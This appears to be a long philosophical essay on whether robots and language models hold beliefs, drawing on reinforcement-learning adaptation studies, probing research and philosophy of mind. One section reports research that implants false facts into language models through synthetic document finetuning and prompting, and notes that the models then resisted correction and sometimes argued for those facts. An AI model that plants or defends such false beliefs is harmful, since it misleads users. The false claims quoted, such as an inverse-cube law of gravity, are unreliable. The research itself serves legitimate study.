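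Helton gives the example of a woman who has learned, on excellent evidence, that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, her friends keep telling her, and she even comes across the market on a Sunday, but she still goes every Friday to shop. According to Helton, her conviction is no longer a belief.

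To make it easier to accept that the woman's conviction isn't a belief, Helton argues that none of the features that make it look like one is enough on its own. People who pretend to be elephants act on the pretence. A man who can't admit to himself that he believes his husband is unfaithful may sincerely say that his husband is faithful. A student who supposes, for the sake of a proof, that some triangle has four sides can reason from that. But each of these examples has only some of the features, while the woman acts on her conviction, sincerely asserts it and reasons from it. It still seems more natural to say that she can't help believing the market is on Fridays.

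Helton has a better reply for less extreme cases: a capacity can exist while something blocks it. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it won't break when dropped. In an experiment that Helton describes, people who were for or against using medicine to improve healthy people's abilities chose one of eight arguments to read. They tended to pick one they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged people to read an argument for the other side, their views became more moderate. They had been able to revise their views all along but had avoided the evidence that would have made them do so. Strong emotion may also block revision, as when a parent won't accept that their child has stolen something.

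This reply makes the test hard to apply. If someone keeps a delusion despite the evidence, we can always suggest that something is blocking its revision, and we seldom know enough about the person's mind to check.

Levy attributes much stubbornness to trust in experts. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct solution to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, she received more than 10,000 letters deriding her, some from people with doctorates in mathematics. Readers who couldn't follow her reasoning would have done better to trust her than their own judgement. People who rely on experts in this way are right to resist arguments that seem convincing to them, unless they learn that the experts have changed their minds or aren't reliable. They may look insensitive to evidence when they are responding to evidence about whom to trust.

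Levy also thinks people don't always believe what they say they believe. In one study Levy cites, Trump voters looked at photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations, and a substantial minority wrongly picked Trump's as the larger, probably to show support for him. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen goes further, holding that many religious and political convictions are a different kind of attitude from factual belief, one that signals group loyalty and doesn't respond to evidence. Levy rejects this division, but both agree that ordinary factual beliefs respond to evidence.

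### Three ways for a robot to respond

It is easier to find out what could change a robot's estimates than what could change a person's mind, because engineers know which parts of the robot can change. New evidence can change its network's weights during training, its estimate of the present situation, or its memory.

Suppose first that the charging robot keeps learning. It found the door in the left passage open on 9 of its first 10 tries, so going left was worth 9 points and going right was worth 6. Then the door stays shut. After *k* further failures, the robot has found the door open 9 times in 10 + *k* tries, and the value of going left is

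10 × 9 / (10 + *k*) = 90 / (10 + *k*)

After five failures this is exactly 6, so the two passages are equally good. After the sixth it is about 5.6, so the robot goes right. A neural network would spread the estimate over many weights, and the estimate would change less neatly, but training has the same kind of effect.

The more experience the robot has, the longer this takes. If it had found the door open on 900 of 1,000 tries, it would need more than 500 failures in a row before it went right. Every failure would lower the estimated chance that the door was open, as it should, and counting all the tries equally would be correct if the door had behaved in the same way throughout. But if someone has locked the door permanently, the robot gives far too much weight to the tries before that.

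Once the robot goes right, it gets no more evidence about the door and may never find out that someone has unlocked it. In this it resembles the people who read only arguments they agreed with. But new evidence could still change its estimate. If someone took the robot back to the left passage after its sixth failure and it found the door open twice, it would put the chance of an open door at 11/18. Going left would then be worth 6.1 points, and the robot would choose it again.

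Now suppose that the engineers freeze the weights before the robot starts work. This is the usual practice with learned controllers, as Domberg and Schildbach (2026) point out in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. The robot can no longer learn how often the door is open, but it can still respond to signs of whether the door is open today. Suppose there is a warning light at the fork, and the robot learned in training that the light is on 80% of the time when the door is closed and 10% of the time when it is open. Before the robot looks at the light, its probability for a closed door is 0.10. If the light is on, this becomes

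(0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

Going left is then worth about 10 × 0.53 = 5.3 points, so the robot goes right. If the light is off, the probability of a closed door falls to about 0.02 and going left is worth 9.8. The estimate moves in the right direction in both cases, though no weight has changed.

The frozen robot can't correct what it has learned about the light. If an electrician miswires the light so that it is always on, the robot will go right every day. Even if it repeatedly saw the light on beside an open door, it would keep treating the light as a sign that the door was closed.

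An agent's memory can change its estimates without further training. Domberg and Schildbach set out the equations of Dreamer, which contain fixed parameters, *θ*, a running memory, *h*, and an estimate of the present situation, *z*. Both *h* and *z* still change at every step after engineers freeze *θ*. A robot with a suitable memory could count its failures at the door and lower its estimate of success after each one without changing a weight. But if the engineers cleared its memory every night, it would start each morning with the old estimate of 0.9. Similarly, the text in a language model's prompt can change the model's answers for as long as it is there.

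### Which response the test requires

Helton's test is neutral between these ways of responding. Revision can be automatic and unconscious, and Helton explicitly extends the test to machines. To apply it, we hold the machine's psychological mechanisms fixed and ask whether evidence could change a given state through them. We therefore have to ask the question separately for each of the robot's states.

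The frozen robot's estimate that the door is probably open today responds to evidence, because the warning light can lower it. Its estimate that the door is open 90% of the time doesn't respond to evidence if that number is in the weights. If someone locks the door and the warning light fails, the robot will go left every morning, find the door closed and go left again the next morning. It is then much like the woman who turns up every Friday for a market that has moved to Sundays, because good evidence produced its 90% estimate too, but nothing the robot observes can now change that estimate.

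One could object that freezing the weights only blocks a capacity that the robot still has. This is plausible if the robot carries its own learning program and the engineers have switched it off, much as padding keeps a glass from breaking while the glass remains fragile. It is less plausible if the robot has no such program and the engineers would have to retrain its network at the factory and load new weights. Helton doesn't count a state as revisable merely because it would change in a different subject, or if its holder became a different kind of creature. Retraining at the factory seems closer to these cases, although a robot that sends its experience to the factory every night and receives new weights every morning would be hard to classify.

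On Helton's view, then, a frozen robot could have beliefs about today's door but none about how often the door is open, even though it uses that frequency to form the beliefs it has. Some will reject the view for this reason, while others may accept this result and say that the 0.9 has become part of how the robot forms beliefs. Either way, revisability isn't enough for belief. Helton offers it only as a necessary condition and adds that a belief may also have to guide action, cause surprise or serve as a premise in many different inferences.

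### When one part of the environment changes

An agent that keeps learning may still fail to revise the right things. Suppose the engineers turn down the fast charger so that it is worth only 3 points, and the robot learns this when they put it beside the charger a few times. Going left is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A robot that updates its model and plans with it will turn right the next time it reaches the fork, even though it hasn't been there since the change. A model-free robot has to go left again before it will switch.

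Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this idea into a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), modelled on the experiments neuroscientists use to test whether people and animals use a model to choose. An agent first learns a task with two end points, T1, worth 4 points, and T2, worth 2. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, and for a while the agent trains only in a small area around T1 that it can't leave. Finally, it trains in the whole environment, and at regular intervals the researchers start it about halfway between the end points to see whether it goes to T2. If the agent can use what it learned near T1 to choose elsewhere in the environment, it goes to T2 from the first test on.

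The researchers used *regret* to measure how far an agent fell short of this. An agent that failed every test for 2,000 training steps and then always succeeded would have a regret of 2,000. On a small grid, an agent that learned a table of transitions and rewards and planned thoroughly had a regret of 0, even when the researchers made it learn much more slowly. Sarsa, a model-free agent, had a regret of about 14,900. The researchers also tested MuZero, which searches with a learned model, on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to get up a hill. MuZero's regret was between about 2,200 and 6,100, depending on its settings, while Sarsa's was 7,300. MuZero therefore adapted better than Sarsa, but not as well as an ideal planner would have.

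Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They called an agent adaptive if it played almost optimally before the change and, after then training only around T1, played almost optimally from everywhere else. They tested agents on a simulated arm with two joints. Each agent saw the arm only as an image and could move its tip to either of two targets. Neither PlaNet, which searches when it acts, nor the second version of Dreamer adapted.

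The predictions of Dreamer's world model help to explain why. Agents of this kind train on examples drawn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. When the researchers left the buffer alone, Dreamer kept predicting too high a reward at T1, because many of its examples dated from when T1 was worth 4. When they emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with new experience, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. The network no longer had any examples from there and lost what it had learned, which engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

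In Helton's terms, the first failure doesn't show that Dreamer couldn't revise its prediction for T1. The old examples blocked the revision, like padding, and the prediction changed when the researchers removed them. In the second failure, Dreamer lost its predictions for other places, although its observations around T1 were not evidence against them. This loss wasn't a rational revision, just as losing a belief through a blow to the head wouldn't be.

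An agent can also revise its model correctly and still choose badly. One of the simpler agents that Wan and colleagues tested learned how T1 had changed but worked out new values only for the places it was in at the time. When the researchers started it from all over the environment, it mostly moved back and forth instead of heading for T2. Wan and colleagues think this is part of MuZero's problem too. Such an agent's predictions respond to the evidence, but it fails at integration, which philosophers treat as a separate test of belief.

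None of these failures is inevitable for an agent with a learned model. Wan and colleagues built an agent that adapted almost perfectly on Mountain Car. It used a simple linear model, in which learning about one situation affects the predictions for only a few others. When they replaced the linear model with a neural network, the agent failed to adapt.

### Later agents

Other researchers soon got deep networks to adapt as well. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changed the rule for discarding old experience. As new experience comes in, the agent discards only the oldest examples from similar situations, so it soon loses what it saw at T1 before the change but keeps its examples from elsewhere. With this rule, PlaNet and the second version of Dreamer adapted much better.

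In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) gave agents separate models for different parts of the environment. When an agent notices an unusual reward, it works out which model is responsible and retrains only that one. They also made the test harder by varying the rewards at random and making an area around T1 slippery after the change. Versions of PlaNet and Dreamer with partial models adapted far better than the originals.

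The old results therefore show that having a model isn't enough for an agent to be able to revise one prediction while keeping the rest, but they don't show that deep networks are incapable of this. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also concludes that learning a model and searching with it don't by themselves establish selective revision, and adds that changing one reward is a narrow test of it.

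More recent work by Domberg and Schildbach deals with robots whose bodies change. A robot with frozen weights compares its world model's predictions with what happens next. If its errors in predicting observations or rewards are unusually large, it resumes training until its performance and learning have stabilized. The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by cutting the speed of three motors in one hind leg to a third. The robot began to stumble and sometimes fell over, but on average it was walking steadily again after about 5,000 steps of new training, or four minutes. In one run it never recovered, and the system eventually ended the attempt.

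They also moved a model car from a simulator to a real track. At first it drove jerkily and crashed, but it became stable after about eight minutes of new training. When the researchers later put socks on its rear wheels, the car sometimes spun out in corners, and it learned to drive a little more slowly.

In these robots, large prediction errors restart training without anyone having to decide that the robot should learn again. The frozen weights are like the padded glass, and strong enough evidence removes the padding. What such a robot has learned about its legs or wheels can therefore pass Helton's test even while its weights are frozen.

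A robot can revise some of its predictions in response to evidence but not others. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* describes a 2026 design based on the third version of Dreamer. Once the robot has started work, it updates only its predictions of how states change, while its reward predictions stay frozen. Such a robot could learn that one of its joints had become stiff, but not that a task was now worth less.

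Old experience is still a problem for newer agents, but discarding it has a drawback. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained a simulated walking figure with the third version of Dreamer until it scored about 900 points per episode, then doubled the force of gravity. An agent that simply continued training averaged 256 points between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, while one that discarded most of its old experience averaged 459. A third agent kept its experience but relearned its model of how things move from scratch. It reached a similar level but did much worse at first.

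When Yang increased gravity by only half, the result reversed. The agent that kept training recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded its old experience reached only about 716, because much of what it discarded was still correct. The right response to a surprise thus depends on how much has changed. Yang's agent can detect a sudden change from its own prediction errors, and did so within 1,000 frames when gravity doubled, but it always discards the same amount of experience.

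### Facts implanted in language models

With language models, researchers can test evidence-sensitivity using ordinary factual claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false information and measured how deeply they came to believe it. For most experiments they used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Some contradicted the training data about earlier events but were quite believable. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

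The researchers compared three methods. In *prompting*, they put the false fact into the instructions the model receives before a conversation, in the most convincing form they could find. In *mechanistic editing*, they made small changes to the weights where the model seems to store a particular fact. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they trained the model further on about 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented the false fact as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web texts.

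They judged belief by three measures. The first, *generality*, is whether the model uses the fact where it is relevant. For example, a model taught that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than 350°F, should use this when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates how much a bakery spends on maintenance. The second, *robustness*, is whether the model keeps asserting the fact when someone challenges it. The third is whether the model's *internal representations* of the fact resemble those of facts it really knows.

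Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in their work almost as readily as the models trained on documents, but often gave them up under pressure. The models trained on documents applied the false claims to related questions and kept them through most challenges, unless the claims were blatantly false. Telling these models that their training had just taught them something false, and that they should answer from common sense and first principles, made only a slight difference. In debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, they usually kept their claims, and some tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test, letting a reasoning model reason for up to 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) made almost no difference to its answers.

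Standard truth probes of the models' internal representations mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and looked for any linear pattern that separated true from false on topics the probe hadn't seen. The probe identified most of the false facts but missed the most believable ones that the model had learned from documents, including all those about events after its original training. But a difference in representation need not mean disbelief. The probe may have reacted to the wording of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

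Some models were also inconsistent. One that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. It is therefore hard to say simply what the model believed, because it could produce the evidence against the law but kept using the law in other tasks.

In a follow-up, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single small model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They tested it on facts that weren't in its training and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. It did so 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after training with 10,000. When a user insisted twice that a fact was wrong, this model gave in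 more often than models trained on documents about that particular fact.

Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believed. Anyone can change its supposed beliefs by replacing the fact in the prompt. This is hardly openness to evidence, because the model has learned to accept whatever appears in that place, however unlikely.

### When resistance counts in favour of belief

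Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of belief, whereas Helton requires a belief to be open to revision. Both can be right up to a point. People who believe that Paris is the capital of France don't change their minds because a stranger denies it, and a model that drops a claim at the first objection was probably only pretending to believe it. Resistance to weak evidence can therefore help to distinguish belief from pretence. But a model that kept to the claim no matter what the evidence was would get the highest score for robustness, even though its state wouldn't be a belief by Helton's standard.

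It is hard to say how strong the evidence in these experiments was. The second model in the debates was right, and the contradictions it pointed out were real. Still, it was one speaker against thousands of documents, and Levy's point about trust suggests that a model could reasonably side with the documents. The message about false training is more troubling because it was true and was evidence against the source itself, which should matter to anyone who relies on a source. But the models could not check it, and a model that gave up what it knew whenever it received such a message would be easy to deceive.

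The way the researchers implanted the facts is better evidence of openness. The model began with the correct temperature for baking cakes, and training on documents changed it. Learning from documents is at least similar to changing one's mind because of a newspaper report, while mechanistic editing is more like the blow to the head. How close the similarity is depends on how training treats the documents. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training data by how often a claim appears, or by favouring sources that look trustworthy. Favouring trustworthy sources is a response to evidence, but repetition is poor evidence if all the documents have the same author. A model in use normally can't train itself on new documents, so its stored facts raise the same question as the 0.9 in the frozen robot.

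A fair test of both ideas would compare how a model responds to evidence of different strengths. A model that believed cakes should be baked at 450°F should ignore a bare denial, become less certain on finding 350°F in several independent cookbooks, and give up the claim after seeing cakes repeatedly burn at 450°F and bake well at 350°F. If it ignored all three, it would look very robust, but we would have reason to doubt that it could revise the claim at all.

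## Why no list of tests defines belief

Openness to evidence can't be all there is to belief, because a thermostat has something like it, and few people would say that a thermostat has beliefs. Its state changes in the right direction when the room cools, which turns the heating on, and changes back when the room warms up.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also gave it the goal that the room should be OK. He added that it has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces, picked McCarthy's claim as his favourite exaggerated claim about computers.

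McCarthy called it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of little use, since we understand thermostats well without it, and he admitted that he was partly trying to provoke. He also listed some loose criteria for the beliefs we ascribe. They should include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly with new observations, be mostly consistent and make sense of what the machine does. He added that we should ascribe as few beliefs as we can, which means ascribing none to a stone.

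The thermostat easily meets these criteria because, with only three possible beliefs, little can go wrong. Anyone who shares Searle's reaction will want a stricter test. Philosophers have proposed several, but those strict enough to exclude the thermostat also tend to exclude animals, infants or some ordinary human beliefs.

### States cut off from the rest of a mind

A thermostat's state is connected only to the furnace. Some states in our own heads are almost as isolated, and we don't regard them as beliefs. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes an experiment by Bela Julesz in which each eye sees a pattern of random dots. The viewer sees a flat surface if the two patterns are identical, but if part of one pattern is shifted sideways, that part seems to stand out or sink back. The viewer then believes that some dots look nearer than others but can't say why. Some state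 in the visual system must register the small difference between the two images, but it would be odd to say that the viewer believes that a dot is slightly closer to the nose on the left retina.

Stich calls such states *subdoxastic*. They carry information and help to produce beliefs, but they lack two features that beliefs normally have. People can usually report their beliefs and become aware of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous": almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief. Suppose a linguist believes that English follows a certain rule, and that if it does, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Other speakers may have the same rule stored in the part of the brain that processes sentences. Even if they agree that the rule would prove Chomsky wrong, they won't draw the conclusion,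 because the stored rule can't serve as a premise.

Gilbert Harman rejected this distinction. He thought that perception involves inference starting from retinal stimulation, and that the premises of an inference are beliefs, so retinal stimulations must be beliefs too. Stich accepts that these early stages may involve inference but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. On Harman's view, every stage that leads from the delivery robot's camera to its prediction of a blocked corridor might count as a belief, including the detection of a yellow patch. On Stich's view, that detection is a good example of a subdoxastic state.

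The robot's state R, which stands for a blocked left corridor, is harder to classify. R can lead to a detour on a delivery and to a left turn on an inspection, so it has more connections than the yellow patch. But it is far from promiscuous. If we learned that the cleaners were on the third floor whenever the left corridor was blocked, we could use this to find them. The robot could do the same only if its world model included the cleaners, and it could learn the rule only by experiencing the pattern itself. It is also unclear how much integration we should expect in a mind this small, since R has little to connect with.

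Integration is not sufficient for belief, since a student can reason freely from something assumed only for the sake of a proof. It may not be necessary either. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, which shares its title with Stich's paper, Declan Smithies imagines that you are disposed to judge that some principle of grammar is true, and you believe that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but you are not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. It seems natural to say that you believe the principle and are being unreasonable. Smithies therefore distinguishes beliefs by their connection with consciousness instead of by integration.

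### Recombining concepts

Another proposal is the *generality constraint*. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that someone who can think that the left corridor is blocked must also be able to think that the left corridor is wet and that the right corridor is blocked. The reasoning is that the original thought draws on two abilities, thinking about the left corridor and grasping what it is for something to be blocked. If these are separate abilities, a thinker should be able to use each of them in other thoughts.

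Nobody can think every combination of things and properties, so *The Generality of Particular Thought* limits the claim to some "reasonable range" of them. The paper criticises two arguments for a strong version of the claim and defends a weaker version. According to *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011), even people who think that conceptual thought requires some such constraint disagree considerably about exactly what it should say.

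A strong version of Evans's requirement seems too strict for animals. Imagine a monkey that can represent a leopard as near, an eagle as near and its sister as asleep, but can't represent an eagle as asleep because this has never mattered to it. We would hardly conclude that the monkey never believes a leopard is nearby. A defender of Evans could answer that the monkey has a simpler state, which we describe with the words "there is a leopard nearby" for lack of better ones. But then we need another reason to deny that this simpler state is a belief.

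The constraint at least suggests an experiment for a learned world model. Suppose that during a robot's training the left corridor was sometimes blocked but never wet, and the right corridor was sometimes wet but never blocked. We then spill water in the left corridor. A robot that represents places and conditions separately should predict that its wheels will slip there. A robot with one undivided code for each familiar situation would have to learn this from scratch.

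Some networks recombine well within a narrow range. The Othello network could handle even impossible arrangements of discs, so it can combine nearly any square with any colour. The Sokoban network can plan a movement in any direction from almost any square. But neither can represent anything beyond its game. Whether they satisfy the constraint depends on whether 64 squares and three possible contents make a reasonable range, and Evans's reasoning doesn't settle that.

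### Language and the idea of a mistake

Davidson set a much higher standard. He thought that belief requires language, partly because without language a belief would have no definite content. When a dog chases a cat up a tree, nothing seems to determine whether the dog thinks the cat went up *the tree* or up *the maple*. The teaching page *Donald Davidson* cites an earlier, similar remark by Wittgenstein that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it tomorrow.

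Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that even if both beliefs and sentences have definite content, it doesn't follow that only language can supply that content. Roskies also doubts that all human beliefs have definite content. The delivery robot's state R raises the same problem. We can narrow down R's content by checking which changes in the building affect R, though probably not to a single English sentence.

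Davidson's main argument, as Roskies reconstructs it, has three premises:

- Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
- Anything that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
- Anything that has the concept of a belief has language.

The second premise is the surprising one. Davidson thought that believing something involves understanding that one could be wrong, and so that things can differ from how one takes them to be. He offered surprise as a sign of this understanding. Someone surprised to find no coins in their pocket realises that they had been mistaken.

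Roskies argues that no single reading of "the concept of a belief" makes all the premises true. On a demanding reading, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to other people. By the usual tests, children can't do this until about four, but two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". It is hard to deny that they have beliefs, so the second premise is false. Some newer experiments suggest that infants can recognise false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the third premise is false instead.

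On a modest reading, the concept requires only a sense that reality can differ from one's expectations. Infants seem to have this sense without language. In experiments by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put one toy and then another behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies mentions that Susan Carey, in work then unpublished, questioned how to interpret some evidence of this kind, so the argument against Davidson isn't conclusive. Infants might also look longer only because an expectation has failed, without thinking that it was wrong.

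Many learning agents also detect failed expectations, as Domberg and Schildbach's robots do before they resume training. If this kind of surprise is enough for having the idea of a mistake, these agents have that idea without language. If surprise requires the thought "I was wrong", they probably aren't surprised, but we can't be sure that Wynn's infants were either. We therefore can't tell whether the robots meet Davidson's condition until we decide how much understanding surprise requires.

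### Truth as a standard

One could also start from what beliefs are supposed to do. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. In their example, if I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my imagining isn't defective just because I am not. If I *believe* it, my belief is defective, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. Carrying information is not enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it.

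Hofweber and colleagues use this condition to argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains a model of the world. Training shapes the model's internal states to help predict the next word. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, the states representing it would serve their purpose, so their falsehood wouldn't count as a defect, though it would in a belief.

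They allow for exceptions when further training rewards a model for truthful answers, when developers train it on text chosen because it is true, or when a camera connects it to its surroundings. Its states may then acquire truth as their standard and so become beliefs. Training on text that merely happens to be true would not have this effect, because whether states are beliefs depends on what they are supposed to do.

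The argument may also count against human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to a simpler argument, that language models can't know anything because they only predict text. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and that we came to track the truth as a means to that end. The same comparison is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues, because if a false belief helped our ancestors to survive, it did what evolution had selected it for, but we still call it defective. One reply is that our beliefs usually help us *by being true*, and that this makes truth a standard for them in its own right. But the accurate parts of a language model's world model also help it to predict text by being true, so they might acquire the same standard.

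Most robots more plausibly meet this condition than a language model trained only on text. The charging robot's model learns by comparing its predictions with what the robot then observes. If it predicts an open door and the door is closed, training treats this as an error. MuZero's hidden states are a less clear case, since training corrects them only where they lead to wrong predictions of rewards, values or policies.

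What a sensor shows can still differ from what is true. If the robot's camera froze on a picture of the open door, a model that predicted the same picture every day would never register an error. Hofweber and colleagues raise this question themselves and note that philosophers have long asked it about human perception.

However, the condition does not exclude thermostats. Designers build a thermostat so that its state matches the temperature, and one that registers "too cold" in a hot room is faulty for that reason.

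### Conscious experience

Most obviously, the thermostat has no experience of the cold. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) gives experience an important place in belief. His example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Joe is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and to infer that there is beer in the house. He is also disposed to say silently to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and to feel surprised if he opens it and finds none. Schwitzgebel calls these last two *phenomenal* dispositions because they are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences.

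Galen Strawson's imaginary "weather watchers" show why someone might want to include experience. They have beliefs and desires about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them. If they do have beliefs, it is because of what they think and experience, since they have no behaviour that could show what they believe. On this view, Joe still believes there is beer in the fridge while he is asleep, because he would have the relevant experiences if the question came up.

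A strict requirement of this kind conflicts with other cases. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that people can believe something without being disposed to judge consciously that it is so. Repressed beliefs, if there are any, would be an example. Stich suggests that a person would have access to a repressed belief if some mechanism weren't blocking it, but he would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature closed to consciousness. The requirement also makes it hard to say what animals and infants believe, since we would first have to answer the equally difficult question of what they experience.

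Schwitzgebel doesn't require experience for belief, since he says that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. He developed his account for human beings. If the delivery robot has no experiences, it lacks all the phenomenal dispositions on the list but may still have many of the others. On Smithies's view, a robot without consciousness could have only subdoxastic states, however well it planned. Measuring the robot's prediction errors wouldn't help decide between these views, because a prediction error isn't a feeling of surprise on either view.

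### Beliefs without sentences

All these conditions are easiest to apply to something that thinks in sentences, and a robot's world model contains none. Some philosophers hold that beliefs *are* sentences in the head, written in a language of thought. Stich notes in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* that one fact they appeal to is how we normally report a belief, by putting a sentence after "believes that". On its own this is weak evidence, because we also report people's weight with numbers, and that doesn't mean there are numbers inside them. McCarthy likewise chose a language for describing a machine's beliefs purely for convenience, without assuming that the machine stored any sentences of that language. Roskies points out that on several accounts the objects of belief are nonlinguistic, such as sets of possible situations.

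A map can do much of what we expect of a belief. It can be wrong, and it can guide different journeys depending on where someone wants to go. It is also integrated in its own way, because when the robot corrects the lift's position on the map, the lift's distance from every room changes at once, without separate inferences.

Maps do have trouble representing some contents. An ordinary floor plan can show that the left corridor is blocked, but not that *either* the left or the right corridor is blocked. A belief state in the engineer's sense can represent this by spreading probability over several maps. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of the corridors is blocked. It gives a probability of 0.5 to a map with the left one blocked, 0.5 to a map with the right one blocked, and 0 to all others. When it sees that the left corridor is clear, the probability of the first map falls to 0 and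 that of the second rises to 1. The robot has gone from "the left or the right corridor is blocked" and "the left one is not blocked" to "the right one is blocked" without representing any of these as a sentence.

No matter how the robot distributes its probabilities over floor plans, it can't represent that the caretaker *thinks* the corridor is blocked, or that corridors in other buildings are usually clear. For that, it would need a model of more than the layout of one building. This limits which beliefs a map-like model can carry, but gives no reason to deny that such a model can carry beliefs at all.

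We can't see what the parts of a vector, which is a list of numbers, stand for. But the same was true of the Othello and Sokoban networks until researchers found out how to read them. Whether a vector carries anything like beliefs depends on what its patterns represent and how the agent uses them, and researchers have to establish this for each network.

### Four criteria for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein have worked out a set of tests that researchers can apply directly to a network's internal states. They ask whether a language model has some way of marking sentences internally as true or false, and whether this mark helps to determine what it writes. They call a representation *belief-like* to the extent that it meets four criteria:

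- **Accuracy**: it should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence**: it should be logically consistent, treat rephrased sentences alike and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity**: researchers should be able to read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- **Use**: it should influence the model's output as a belief would.

The need for more than one criterion became clear when probes failed on negated sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell from a language model's internal activity whether a sentence was true, and the probes were highly accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over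 80% to between 40 and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy was this low even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

The probes must have relied on something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. Adding negations fixes only this problem. In any usable set of test sentences, the true ones will also be widely accepted and easy to verify online, and a probe could be detecting either property instead of truth.

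Coherence alone is no safer a test. We can check it without knowing the answers. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe could be coherent too. A probing method that Collin Burns and colleagues based mainly on coherence also failed when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite some weak evidence against uniformity. Other researchers found that truth seemed to correspond to different directions in a model's activity for positive and negative statements about cities.

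Researchers can test whether a model uses a supposed belief by intervening on it. A model that normally recommends an umbrella in the rain might recommend a newspaper after they alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry". The test is difficult because we seldom know a language model's goals. A model with the goal of informing us and one with the goal of deceiving us would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would write different things.

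The criteria need some changes before they can apply to the charging robot, which neither stores nor reads sentences. For accuracy, we can score its predictions. A common measure is the *Brier score*, here the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happens, counting an open door as 1 and a closed door as 0. If the door is open nine days in ten, a robot that always gives it a 0.9 chance of being open gets

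0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.6 would score 0.18 and certainty that the door is open would score 0.10, so the robot does best when its prediction matches the true frequency.

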